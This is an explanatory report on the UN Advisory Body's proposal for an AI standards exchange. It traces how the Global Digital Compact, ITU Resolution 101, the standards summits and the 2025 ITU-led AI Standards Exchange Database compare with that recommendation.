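# The UN advisory body's proposed AI standards exchange (Recommendation 3 of "Governing AI for Humanity") and what followed

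## The problem with AI standards and what Recommendation 3 proposed (2018 to September 2024)

In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) proposed an AI standards exchange as the third of seven recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The exchange would be a forum where standards bodies, technology companies, civil society groups and scientists keep a register of definitions and standards for AI, debate the quality of those standards and look for gaps. In July 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and partners launched an online database of standards under the same name.

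### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a published document that sets out requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, process, service or system. It might specify a test method or data format, define vocabulary, or describe how an organisation should manage risk. Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a law or contract refers to it.

The Advisory Body's figures cover standards from four organisations. ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies. Its members are states, and it develops technical standards alongside its other work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are outside the UN. Their members are national standards bodies, which take part in technical committees, and they write AI standards jointly through a subcommittee called SC 42. The Institute of Electrical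 and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes its own standards. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce also names the Internet Engineering Task Force and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute as prominent standards bodies.

A voluntary standard can gain force through law, as under the EU's AI Act. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, lists the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems as risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states them in general terms, and European standards bodies can turn them into detailed "harmonised" standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", as OXIL's *Harmonising AI* (2021) explained when the Act was still a draft. Authorities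 then assume that the product meets the legal requirement the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then make its own case that the method is sufficient.

Contracts are a simpler channel. A hospital can name a standard in its call for bids, and the supplier that signs the contract then has a duty to the hospital to meet it. Trade rules are a third channel. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments, with some exceptions, to base their technical regulations on existing relevant international standards. A standard can therefore shape regulations in countries that had no representative on the committee that wrote it.

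ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms published in July 2022, shows how quickly a standard can spread. The European standards body CEN approved the text without modification in June 2023. According to the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989 (2023), the standards bodies of 34 countries then had to adopt it as a national standard, and withdraw any conflicting national standard, by December of that year. Companies did not have to use the vocabulary. But in about six months, one set of definitions had replaced any conflicting national ones across most of Europe, so their quality matters.

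### From the interim report to the final one

The Secretary-General set up the Advisory Body in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, civil society and universities, and each served in a personal capacity. Two months later they published the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), which covered standards in a few paragraphs. The members saw several important efforts to write technical and ethical standards for AI, but little alignment among those efforts. They thought the UN could help because its membership is global, and they outlined a large role for it, including "developing common socio-technical standards", meaning standards that cover effects on people and society as well as technical performance.

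Members conceded that such standards needed more research and more involvement from civil society. They warned against pursuing technical compatibility alone. They also suggested new global standards for measuring AI's electricity and water use. In a table of possible UN functions, they included building global consensus on standards by working with national standards bodies, and allowed 12 to 24 months to set up this function.

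The Advisory Body listed standard-setting among the subjects it would study more closely before its final report. It then held 18 "deep dives" on particular issues with more than 500 experts and collected more than 250 written submissions. By September 2024, members no longer wanted the UN to develop AI standards, because they had come to see the number of standards as part of the problem.

### The diagnosis

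The Advisory Body began its case by describing how people used to judge AI, through the Turing Test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human, and through computer victories at chess, Go, poker and the quiz show Jeopardy. These contests were easy to follow and captured the public imagination, but members considered them neither rigorous nor particularly scientific. By the Advisory Body's count, the combined number of formal AI standards from ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE then rose from 3 in 2018 to 16 in 2020, 58 in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 117 by June 2024.

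The 117 standards divide into groups of 79, 29 and 9, which, going by the order of the chart's legend, belong to ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE respectively. On that reading, ITU added 32 of the 43 new standards in 2023. The count warrants some caution because it extends a mapping exercise from June 2023, leaves out every other standards body, and treats a short glossary and a full test procedure as one standard each. It shows that committees were busy, but not how many companies used the standards. In a footnote, the Advisory Body also listed the White House's voluntary AI commitments and the EU's codes of practice as emerging standards, which is a loose use of the term, since neither comes from a standards body.

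The more serious complaint was that the standards, which committees had mostly written to answer specific questions, shared no common language. The Advisory Body found no agreed definition of fairness, safety or transparency, and no agreed way to measure them, though the terms appear constantly in discussions of AI. It acknowledged recent work on the problem by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but did not consider it solved.

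A related complaint was that technical and ethical standards had diverged. Engineers wrote some standards for narrow technical purposes or for a company's internal checks, while others were meant to include broad ethical principles. Computer scientists and social scientists often interpreted the same concept differently. The Advisory Body considered a combined, socio-technical approach promising but said it remained an aspiration.

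It then pointed out that few agreed standards dealt with the energy consumption of AI, and that standards committees did not integrate human rights into their work. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, independently supported the concern about human rights. It argued that EU policymakers appeared to be relying on technical standards for the detail of fundamental rights protection, although standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make such decisions. This problem is harder to solve than a missing definition, because a committee of engineers can agree on a clear test for fairness without having the legitimacy to decide how much unfairness the law should tolerate.

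Finally, businesses, including small and medium-sized firms in developing countries, told the Advisory Body during its consultations that fragmented governance and inconsistent standards raised their costs. This is plausible, since a firm that sells in several markets may have to test and document the same product several times. But the Advisory Body based the claim on these consultations and did not estimate the cost.

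### One word in three documents

Transparency is a good test of the diagnosis because it is so widely endorsed. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which 73 included transparency, more than any other principle.

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is meant to provide a shared vocabulary for other standards. It defines a system as transparent when "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders", as quoted by the compliance firm Holistic AI in *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*. The definition does not specify which information is appropriate or which stakeholders are relevant.

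IEEE took another approach with its standard 7001, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Winfield and colleagues, describing the draft a year earlier, report that it defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of something the system did, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. To make transparency testable, the drafters set a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property that a given level requires.

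The public framework in this comparison is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group of the European Commission published in 2019. It splits transparency into traceability, explainability and communication.

| Document | What transparency consists of | Audience | Must people learn that they are dealing with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Appropriate information about the system | "Relevant stakeholders" | No such requirement |
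| IEEE 7001 (2021 draft) | Honest, meaningful information about the causes of behaviour | Five groups, each with its own score | Only for a score with the general public |
| EU expert group guidelines | Traceability, explainability and communication | Users and other people whom the system affects | Yes |

A fictional care robot helps an elderly patient at home. Its manufacturer fits a recorder so that investigators can play back an accident, but supplies nothing else. Under the IEEE draft, the recorder earns level 1 with accident investigators, and the robot complies because a system only has to reach level 1 with at least one audience. It would be hard to call the robot transparent under ISO/IEC 22989, because the patient and the carers are surely relevant and have received no information. The robot also falls short of the EU guidelines, because the recorder helps with traceability but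 nobody has explained or communicated anything.

Now suppose the manufacturer adds a clear manual and a description of the robot's training data, design and limits. On a plain reading, the robot now satisfies ISO/IEC 22989. It also reaches level 1 for users under the IEEE draft, where a manual is enough for that level. But the robot phones the patient's relatives every evening with a report, in a natural voice, and never mentions that a machine is calling. This breaches the EU guidelines. The robot also loses level 1 for the general public under the IEEE draft, though it still complies overall because the draft scores each audience separately. Winfield and colleagues had warned that simply stating that a system complies would mislead, and that an honest claim has to list the level for each audience.

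The disagreement extends beyond these three texts. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including ISO/IEC 22989, the EU guidelines and the AI Act, against a list of criteria. At least two of the researchers rated each document, and a larger group settled differences between their ratings. No two documents' concepts of transparency were fully compatible. ISO/IEC 22989 was the only one that did not require disclosing that a system uses AI, and the only one that did not name people who are affected without being users. (The comparison included IEEE 7000, on ethical design, not IEEE 7001.) Many ratings were "unclear" because the texts were vague.

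The Advisory Body was right about the facts, but they don't clearly call for a single definition. Winfield and colleagues argued that there may be no universally acceptable definition of any ethical value, and that a standard needs only a definition precise enough for its own purpose. An accident investigator and a patient, for example, do need different things. Genovesi and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their comparison and saw a substantial need for clarification and standardisation, particularly for companies that must comply with the AI Act. The two positions are closer than they look, because a company can work with five definitions if it can see which one applies to it and how they differ. At present it has to find that out by reading the documents itself.

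In November 2025 ISO and IEC published *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, which aims to make the terminology for transparency consistent. It refers to ISO/IEC 22989 for the basic concept and sorts the information that a stakeholder might want, including labour practices, environmental effects and the data behind a model. IEEE 7001 is free to read, but a copy of the ISO/IEC document costs 181 Swiss francs, so a small firm may have to pay before it can compare definitions.

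### What the exchange would do

Recommendation 3 gave the exchange three tasks. The first was to keep a register of definitions and of "applicable standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems". This wording doesn't cover everything published on AI. It clearly includes a standard for testing the accuracy of a medical system, but may not include one on how a company should organise its AI department. A useful entry for a word like transparency would list the competing definitions with the purpose of each, so compiling it would take more judgement than collecting titles.

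The exchange would also debate and evaluate the standards and the processes for creating them. This is the boldest part of the recommendation, because outsiders could ask who sat on a committee, who could afford to attend, and whether any of the participants knew human rights law. They could also argue that a standard was bad. But the bodies under review would be members of the exchange, and the Advisory Body did not explain who would settle disputes or what would happen to a standard that was judged poorly. The exchange would have had to rely on embarrassment and persuasion, which can slowly work on organisations that compete for users and reputation.

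The remaining task was to identify gaps where the world needed new standards. Energy consumption was the obvious first candidate because both of the Advisory Body's reports had raised it. Writing the missing standards would remain the job of ITU, ISO/IEC, IEEE or another body, not the exchange.

The exchange's members would come from national and international standards bodies, technology companies and civil society, plus representatives of an international scientific panel that the Advisory Body proposed in its first recommendation. (Governments later committed to creating such a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.) The list does not include governments, but many of them would have had a voice through ITU, and the Advisory Body's second recommendation proposed a separate forum for them, a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance. That dialogue could also discuss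 the definitions of terms in AI standards, so its role overlapped with the exchange's. The Advisory Body wanted the exchange to stay in close contact with both the panel, which would help it on technical questions, and the dialogue, which would help it on moral, legal and political ones.

The Advisory Body wanted the UN system to act as a clearing house that gathers standards and passes on information about them, and said explicitly that the UN should not add more standards of its own. The UN would bring together the widest possible range of standards bodies, help their technical standards work across borders, and feed new knowledge about socio-technical standards into their discussions. The exchange would build on existing catalogues such as Britain's AI Standards Hub. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, proposed in Recommendation 7, would support it. The exchange would also inform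 training programmes in poorer countries and could share tools that let organisations check their own compliance with a standard.

To start, the Advisory Body suggested a summit on AI standards that ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE could lead jointly, "if appropriately agreed", with yearly follow-ups to maintain momentum. It wanted the UN human rights office, the International Labour Organization, the World Trade Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization, the OECD and UNESCO to take part, so that economic, ethical and human rights questions would be considered alongside technical ones from the beginning. ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE were the organisations best placed to convene the summit, but their leading it was awkward because the exchange was supposed to evaluate their standards and procedures.

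The text is not entirely consistent about how far the forum's powers would reach. The clearing house would handle standards "that would apply globally", and the closing paragraph describes a forum for "discussing and agreeing on standards", which goes well beyond filing them. On a generous reading, members would agree among themselves which existing standards deserved wide use, and the standards bodies would keep their independence. A suspicious national standards body could read this as the beginning of a UN approval process. The Advisory Body seems to have expected some resistance. It granted in a footnote that even a clearing house might look like a challenging task, and pointed to progress towards a global minimum tax to show that countries can cooperate on complicated matters.

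The Advisory Body wrote that, for the time being, the UN should be no more than a forum. But if safety standards became formal over time, an eventual international agency could use them as a basis for monitoring and verification. Such an agency would need criteria for a safe system before it could check one, and shared standards could supply those criteria. The Advisory Body did not propose the agency, but discussed it as something that might become necessary if the risks of AI grew more acute.

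The report was non-binding advice that the Secretary-General had requested from the body's 39 members. They described it as a majority consensus, and said that none of them should have to endorse every point and that their employers had not endorsed it. An exchange needed governments to ask for one or standards bodies to build one themselves. In September 2024, governments were finishing their own text, the Global Digital Compact.

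## What governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact and in New Delhi (April to October 2024)

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, on 22 September 2024. Its objectives cover internet access, the digital economy, online safety, data and AI. Its only paragraph on AI standards is one sentence long. That sentence had its final wording by 11 July, when the Advisory Body had published only its interim report, which did not propose an exchange. The Advisory Body published its final report about two months later.

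### How the sentence changed

The UN missions of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations as "co-facilitators", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 1 April. Three revisions whose wording can be traced followed before the adopted version.

| Version | Whom governments call on | What these bodies should promote | Organisation named | What the standards should uphold |
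|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April, paragraph 49(c) | International and national standards bodies | Harmonisation of AI standards | None | Safety, reliability, environmental sustainability, gender equality, human rights |
| Revision 1, 15 May, paragraph 55 | International, regional and national standards bodies | Development and application of AI standards | ITU | Safety, reliability, sustainability, gender equality, human rights |
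| Revision 2, 26 June, paragraph 56 | Standards bodies | Development and application of interoperable AI standards | World Standards Cooperation | Safety, reliability, sustainability, human rights |
| Revision 3, 11 July, paragraph 57 | Standards bodies | Development and adoption of interoperable AI standards | None | Safety, reliability, sustainability, human rights |
| Adopted text, 22 September, paragraph 58 | Standards bodies | Development and adoption of interoperable AI standards | None | Safety, reliability, sustainability, human rights |

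The co-facilitators dropped "harmonization", the most ambitious word in the zero draft, in revision 1 and asked for interoperable standards instead in revision 2. Harmonising standards means removing the differences between them, whereas interoperable standards can differ as long as the systems or assessments built on them work together. For instance, harmonising the definitions of transparency would push ISO/IEC and IEEE towards a common text. Under interoperability, they could keep separate definitions, provided that a company could reuse a result obtained under one for the other.

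Revision 1, reproduced on Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) page, also added regional bodies. These had been an obvious omission, since European standards bodies write the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. The more contentious addition was that all these bodies should collaborate "building on work by ITU". That phrase would have made the work of ITU, the only UN agency among them, the starting point for the others.

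The co-facilitators replaced that wording six weeks later, in revision 2, which the United Nations published on 26 June. They substituted a request to collaborate through, "inter alia", the World Standards Cooperation, the standing partnership of IEC, ISO and ITU. This recognised three organisations but still left out IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Revision 3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), mentioned no organisation.

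The list of values also shrank. Revision 1 replaced "environmental sustainability" with "sustainability", a looser word that weakens the link to AI's energy use. Revision 2 dropped gender equality, but every version of the sentence ends with the UN Sustainable Development Goals it is meant to serve, in brackets, and these always include Goal 5, on gender equality. After revision 3 the negotiators changed nothing of substance in the sentence, though they added Goal 3, on health, to the brackets.

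Related provisions also disappeared. In the zero draft, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* page gives in full, the planned Scientific Panel would help develop "AI definitions and taxonomies". This was the closest any of these drafts came to the register in Recommendation 3, although it would have given the job to scientists rather than a forum of standards bodies. The provision remained in revision 1, but Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists it among the deletions in revision 2. The zero draft also had a yearly dialogue promoting AI safety standards, which the co-facilitators removed in revision 1. A general aim of supporting interoperable "safety standards" lasted until revision 3.

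### Why no organisation is named

The drafts include no reasons for these changes, and the later negotiations were hard to follow from outside. On 12 July the co-facilitators sent governments revision 3 under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a government objects before a deadline. The General Assembly first used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* by the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. In Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact*, civil society groups complained that revision 3, unlike the earlier drafts, was not public. By 16 July the European Union, the G77 group of developing countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had objected, according to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024).

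Outsiders got one more chance to comment, on 22 August. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* notes that it was their first since the talks had moved behind closed doors in July. The IGF Policy Network on AI, a group attached to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, proposed calling on "regulatory agencies" as well as standards bodies, and asking for common "regulatory norms" alongside the standards. Negotiators did not adopt the proposal, which would have given the sentence more force because regulators can make a standard compulsory.

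Revision 4 followed in late August, again under the silence procedure. The internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter reported in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that it differed only slightly from revision 3. This time Russia and members of the G77, including India and Iran, broke the silence. They objected mainly to references to human rights and to the condemnation of internet shutdowns. Kleinwächter does not mention AI standards among their main objections.

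Governments most likely left out the names because they disagreed about which organisation should lead on AI standards. Elsewhere in the Compact, they praised ITU by name for connecting people to the internet, and revision 4 relied on ITU more for this than earlier drafts had, as Fiona Alexander (2024) observed on a mailing list for people following the talks. In the AI section, however, revisions 1 and 2 mentioned ITU's AI for Good summit, but by revision 3 all references to ITU were gone. This explanation is an inference from the texts, and governments may have made some of the cuts simply to shorten the document.

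### What paragraph 58 commits governments to

In a paragraph of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, as adopted, governments "call on" standards bodies to collaborate. ISO, IEC and IEEE are not parties to the Compact, so the call does not bind them. Governments made no commitments of their own in that paragraph. They created no exchange or register, provided no budget and set no deadline, although they set 2030 as the date for many of the Compact's other goals.

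Governments used much firmer language in paragraph 56, where they "commit to" establishing the Scientific Panel and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both within the UN. Under paragraph 57, the President of the General Assembly should appoint two co-facilitators during the session then under way, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out the terms for both bodies. These commitments are not legally binding, but they came with an assigned task and a deadline, and governments assigned no comparable task for standards.

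In paragraph 63 of the Compact, the negotiators asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for AI training and capacity that take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a Global Fund on AI. Revision 3 did not contain that reference, so they added it between July and September. They could have added a reference to the standards exchange in the same way.

The Compact's general follow-up covers paragraph 58. Governments asked the Secretary-General to map how UN bodies and others contribute to carrying out the Compact, and they decided to hold a high-level review during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027. Standards bodies can therefore report how they have collaborated, but paragraph 58 contains no target, so reviewers will have little to measure the reports against.

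### ITU's account of the Compact

In 2025, ITU wrote in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that paragraphs 58, 59 and 60 of the Compact "proposed the establishment of an AI Standards Exchange" to help people share information about standards. In the numbered text, which is available on a page ITU hosts, none of the three paragraphs proposes an exchange or uses the word. Paragraph 58 is the call for collaboration. In paragraph 59, governments promise to promote AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity, and in paragraph 60 they encourage partnerships for education, training and access to AI models, data and computing power.

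The Advisory Body proposed the exchange, and people in the field still understood this in October 2024. The American National Standards Institute's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) listed the exchange among the recommendations of *Governing AI for Humanity* and mentioned the Compact separately. ITU probably confused the two UN documents, which came out in the same month. A shared catalogue of standards can fairly be called a response to the Compact's call, since compiling one is a form of collaboration. But saying that the Compact proposed the exchange presents the advice of 39 experts as a proposal by the UN's member states, and implies that governments gave the database a mandate when they did not.

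### Resolution 101

Three weeks after adopting the Compact, many of the same governments met in New Delhi for the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which meets every four years to set the priorities for ITU's standards work. According to ITU's *WTSA-24 snapshot report*, 3,700 participants from 164 countries took part, including people with badges for associated events. The delegates passed eight new resolutions, one of which, ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), is about AI.

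Its main instruction is for the study groups, the committees that write ITU's standards, to "continue work on applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies). Examples include running and managing networks, saving energy, reliability and security. The groups should also review their AI standards periodically. The head of ITU's standardisation bureau must help members share information about ITU's own work in this field. With ITU's other leaders, the bureau head should look for chances to cooperate with outside organisations "as appropriate" and give developing countries technical guidance.

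Delegates told study groups to stay within their existing mandates and tied the groups' work on AI to telecommunications and ICTs. A standard for using AI to predict faults in a mobile network clearly falls within these limits, but one for testing software that screens job applicants would be hard to fit in. Some clauses addressed to others are broader. Delegates asked ITU's leaders to support its AI for Good platform in finding uses of AI that advance the Sustainable Development Goals, and they invited members to contribute to international standards work on AI technologies, including work by other organisations. In the preamble, delegates noted that many other organisations were developing AI standards within their own mandates.

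The Internet Society's summary of the outcomes, *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), reports that several proposals had a broad scope but that the approved resolution covers only AI in support of telecommunications and ICTs. It traces the resolution to three submissions: one from the Asia-Pacific region, one from a group of former Soviet states, and a joint one from Australia, Canada and the United States. APT's *New Res (AI)*, a page of the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity that appears to describe the first of these, lists a Chinese lead and supporting contacts from India, Malaysia and Iran. That proposal's title referred to ensuring AI "safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications and ICTs. In the adopted text, trustworthiness appears only in the preamble, and the closest reference to safety is the word "safe" in the title of a General Assembly resolution.

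The limit can be read broadly, however, because "ICTs" is a broad term and the examples extend to "services and applications". A study group could argue that a medical app belongs on the list. ITU was already working well beyond network equipment. In a press release six days before the assembly closed, ITU (2024) said that its AI standards supported healthcare, agriculture and road safety. It counted more than 100 published AI standards and over 150 in development, compared with the 79 that the Advisory Body's chart appears to give it for June 2024. Resolution 101 didn't require ITU to stop any of this work, but it didn't endorse a general role for ITU in AI standards either.

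In the resolution, delegates recognised the importance of an AI standards summit taking place alongside the assembly, but they did not mention the Compact, the Advisory Body or a database.

### The first summit and the promised database

ITU, ISO and IEC held this first International AI Standards Summit from 14 to 18 October. On the opening day they announced a second one, which South Korea's standards agency would host in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. Their joint announcement, which the trade publication The Auditor (2024) reprinted, described the summit as a direct answer to the Advisory Body's call for one. That description fits the idea of a yearly summit, but the organisers had almost certainly begun planning the New Delhi meeting before the report came out the previous month. They also led the summit without IEEE, which the Advisory Body had suggested as a joint leader. ITU's *Help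 us ensure that AI standards create a better world* (2024) described the three organisations as the leading developers of international technical standards and presented the summit as part of their common effort.

The announcement also included the first public mention of the database. Seizo Onoe, the head of ITU's standardisation bureau, said that the three organisations were developing an AI standards database, and called it a key priority for the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office had run the August consultation on the Compact. Neither this announcement nor ITU's press release of 18 October included a completion date, but ITU reported in its 2025 account that the three organisations had proposed at the New Delhi summit to set up the database by 2025, in response to the Compact.

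ITU, ISO and IEC made this promise in October 2024 with the envoy's encouragement but without an instruction from the assembly. It covered much less than Recommendation 3. A database can hold the register of standards, but the three organisations did not offer to compare competing definitions, let outsiders challenge the quality of a standard, or search for missing standards.

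## The database and the standards summits (2025 and 2026)

ITU, ISO and IEC met their deadline, launching the AI Standards Exchange Database on 11 July 2025 at ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, nine months after the New Delhi announcement. The database opened with more than 700 entries. IEEE joined as a partner, as did Britain's AI Standards Hub and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards.

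The word "exchange" already had more than one meaning, since ITU also used "International AI Standards Exchange" as the title for that whole day of talks. IEEE (2025) announced that the exchange included over 100 of its standards, called it a "centralized repository", and said the Advisory Body's report had prompted it. ITU credited the Compact instead, but by June 2026 it was making the vaguer claim, on its page for the *AI Standards Exchange Database*, that the Compact and Resolution 101 "reinforced" the project.

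### How the database works

ITU runs the database, but each standards body describes its own documents. According to the database's FAQ, which the librarian Price (2025) reproduced in *Research Tools* on launch day, every body appoints a "focal point" who collects the details from its technical committees. ITU gives that person access to add and update entries.

The catalogue is one of three parts. The second carries news of new standards and their uses. At the launch, ITU's Bilel Jamoussi listed "networking" alongside the news, which would have been the nearest thing to a forum, but by June 2026 ITU described this part as news only. The third part is training, which ITU describes as access to courses from standards bodies and other providers, although its briefing for member states (ITU, 2026) still listed it as "coming in 2026".

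ITU sorts the documents into international standards, national standards, technical reports, technical specifications, technical papers, guides and "other publications". At the launch, Jamoussi demonstrated a search for standards on AI in health. Narrowing the results to IEEE left three, each with a link to the standard.

Under ITU's scheme, for example, an entry for ISO and IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* would start with general information: the title, the issuing bodies and their subcommittee SC 42, an abstract, the type of document (an international standard), the date, the status (published) and a web link. The next fields cover the use of AI: the industry, the human activity that the AI system automates, the application area, and a description of any use cases, with links. These fields suit this taxonomy badly because it applies to every industry and doesn't automate any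 activity, though they would suit a standard for software that reads X-rays. The last few fields record other attributes, such as whether the work is open source and where to find any code.

The reader would then follow the link and buy the taxonomy from ISO, because the database doesn't store the documents. It has no field for definitions either, so someone comparing how standards define transparency would still have to obtain and read each one.

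### The missing committee

At the launch, Jamoussi promised a steering committee made up of all the contributing standards bodies. In its 2025 account, ITU called this a Coordination Committee and said it would oversee the database's governance, updates and metadata fields, and keep contributions coming. According to the FAQ, the committee would also handle the scheme for classifying documents. Companies, civil society groups and scientists would have no seats.

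It is unclear whether the committee exists. The FAQ described ITU as "establishing" it in July 2025. In January 2026, the secretariat gave ITU's advisory group on standardisation a paper on the database "and its governance", which delegates were asked only to note, according to ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan (Geneva, 26-30 January 2026)* (2026). ITU mentioned no committee in its March report to its Council on the database, or on the database's own page in June.

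### What the totals count

The database had over 700 entries at launch. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), dated 30 March 2026, gave a count of over 800, and by June there were more than 870. Part of the increase may come from new contributors. At launch the entries came from IEC, ISO, ITU, IEEE and the IETF. A year later, *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026) also listed the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and TTA, a South Korean telecommunications standards body.

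These totals aren't directly comparable with the Advisory Body's 117, so they don't show that the number of AI standards grew sevenfold in two years. The database covers more organisations than the Advisory Body did, and includes drafts, technical reports, papers and guides as well as formal standards. The Advisory Body's chart appears to show 9 IEEE standards in June 2024, whereas IEEE listed over 100 in the database 13 months later. IEEE is very unlikely to have published 90 AI standards in that time, so most of the difference must come from what each count treats as an AI standard.

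The drafts are useful, however, because a committee considering a new project can see whether another organisation already has one under way. A list of only published standards would show this too late.

### What the launch panel expected

The database's makers made this kind of coordination central to their case. ITU's Seizo Onoe argued that no single organisation can cover every area of technology, so standards bodies need to complement one another and see what the others are doing. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, emphasised outside users, saying that a single point of access would help policymakers, regulators, companies and developers. Both remarks are in the transcript on Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) page.

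The only evidence came from Paul Gaskell, a British government official, who said that users had found the AI Standards Hub's database helpful and that it had increased awareness and understanding of AI standards. He gave no figures, but the claim is believable because finding the right standard among hundreds is tedious.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy who had encouraged the project, described a broader task than building a database. He said the proliferation of standards often confused governments and companies, and that some standards might overlap or be unfit for purpose. He wanted standards bodies to meet regularly to discuss them, examine how they were working in practice, take in feedback and reduce the overlap. This is close to the debate and evaluation in Recommendation 3, which a catalogue can't provide. When Jamoussi asked whether the database would be useful, Gill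 said he wasn't sure he would answer directly. He warned that centralisation would not help in such a young field, and called for links to the Scientific Panel and the UN's policy dialogue on AI.

IEEE's president, Kathleen Kramer, compared the shared enthusiasm to support for world peace, which everyone favours but somebody has to work out how to achieve. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, called the database a valuable step, but said "it's just that" and that standards bodies would ultimately be judged by the real impact of their standards. (The transcript attributes this to Gaskell, but Jamoussi had just called on Metzger and thanked him by name afterwards.) Metzger did not say how anyone would measure that impact. Measurement of the database's own impact could start with counting the regulators who rely on it, or the duplicate projects that committees drop after finding each other's drafts.

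### The Seoul summit

Several of the panellists pointed to the second International AI Standards Summit as the place for the next steps. ITU, ISO and IEC held it in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. The organisers expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported about 270 from 49 countries, including people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Session topics included risk management, interoperability, digital infrastructure and training.

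The main result was the Seoul Statement, in which IEC, ISO and ITU made four commitments:

1. To "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions" when they develop standards.
2. To deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other.
3. To strengthen an inclusive community of many kinds of stakeholders that develops and applies AI standards.
4. To improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on training and other capacity building.

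The first two commitments respond to complaints in the Advisory Body's report. The one on human rights is worded more cautiously, since an organisation can deepen its understanding without changing any standards. The three organisations go further in a sentence below that commitment, writing that standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle". But they set no deadlines and named nobody to check on progress. They did not mention the database or an exchange, and promised no work on shared definitions or on evaluating existing standards.

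In its March 2026 report to the Council, ITU wrote that the summit "adopted" the statement, which overstates the participants' role. The three organisations issued it at 9 a.m. on the first day, before the participants could have negotiated anything. IEEE, a partner in the database, was not party to the commitments.

ITU's advisory group received the Seoul Statement "for information" in January 2026. The same meeting had a fuller agenda item on human rights, with a survey of how ITU's standards committees handle them and a comparison with other standards bodies. Thirty European countries and the European Union responded to both. The group had already asked ITU's secretariat in May 2025 to continue working on human rights, so the Seoul Statement did not start this work.

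### What followed in 2026

ITU described the standards summits as annual in its March report. It then announced a standards programme within AI for Good, which was held in Geneva from 7 to 10 July (ITU, *International AI Standards Track during the AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, 2026). Onoe did not mention a third standards summit in his account of that week. He focused on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and on a new ITU group to work on identity and trust for them. ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris. By then ITU, ISO and IEC had also published a paper on what the standards system can offer for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

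These projects do little for the proposed exchange, though they may well lead to useful standards. Onoe presented the database as giving "a full picture of emerging AI standards", but the seven contributors he named do not include the European standards body CEN.

### The result against Recommendation 3

| What the Advisory Body proposed | What existed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A register of standards | Yes, with more than 870 entries, though some important bodies are missing |
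| A register of definitions | No; the entries have no field for them |
| Debate and evaluation of standards | No reviews or ratings in the database; general discussion at summits |
| A search for gaps | Not in the database; ITU supports a gap analysis elsewhere |
| Standards bodies as members | Yes, seven contribute |
| Technology companies and civil society as members | They can attend summits, but have no announced role in the database |
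| The Scientific Panel as a member | No announced role |

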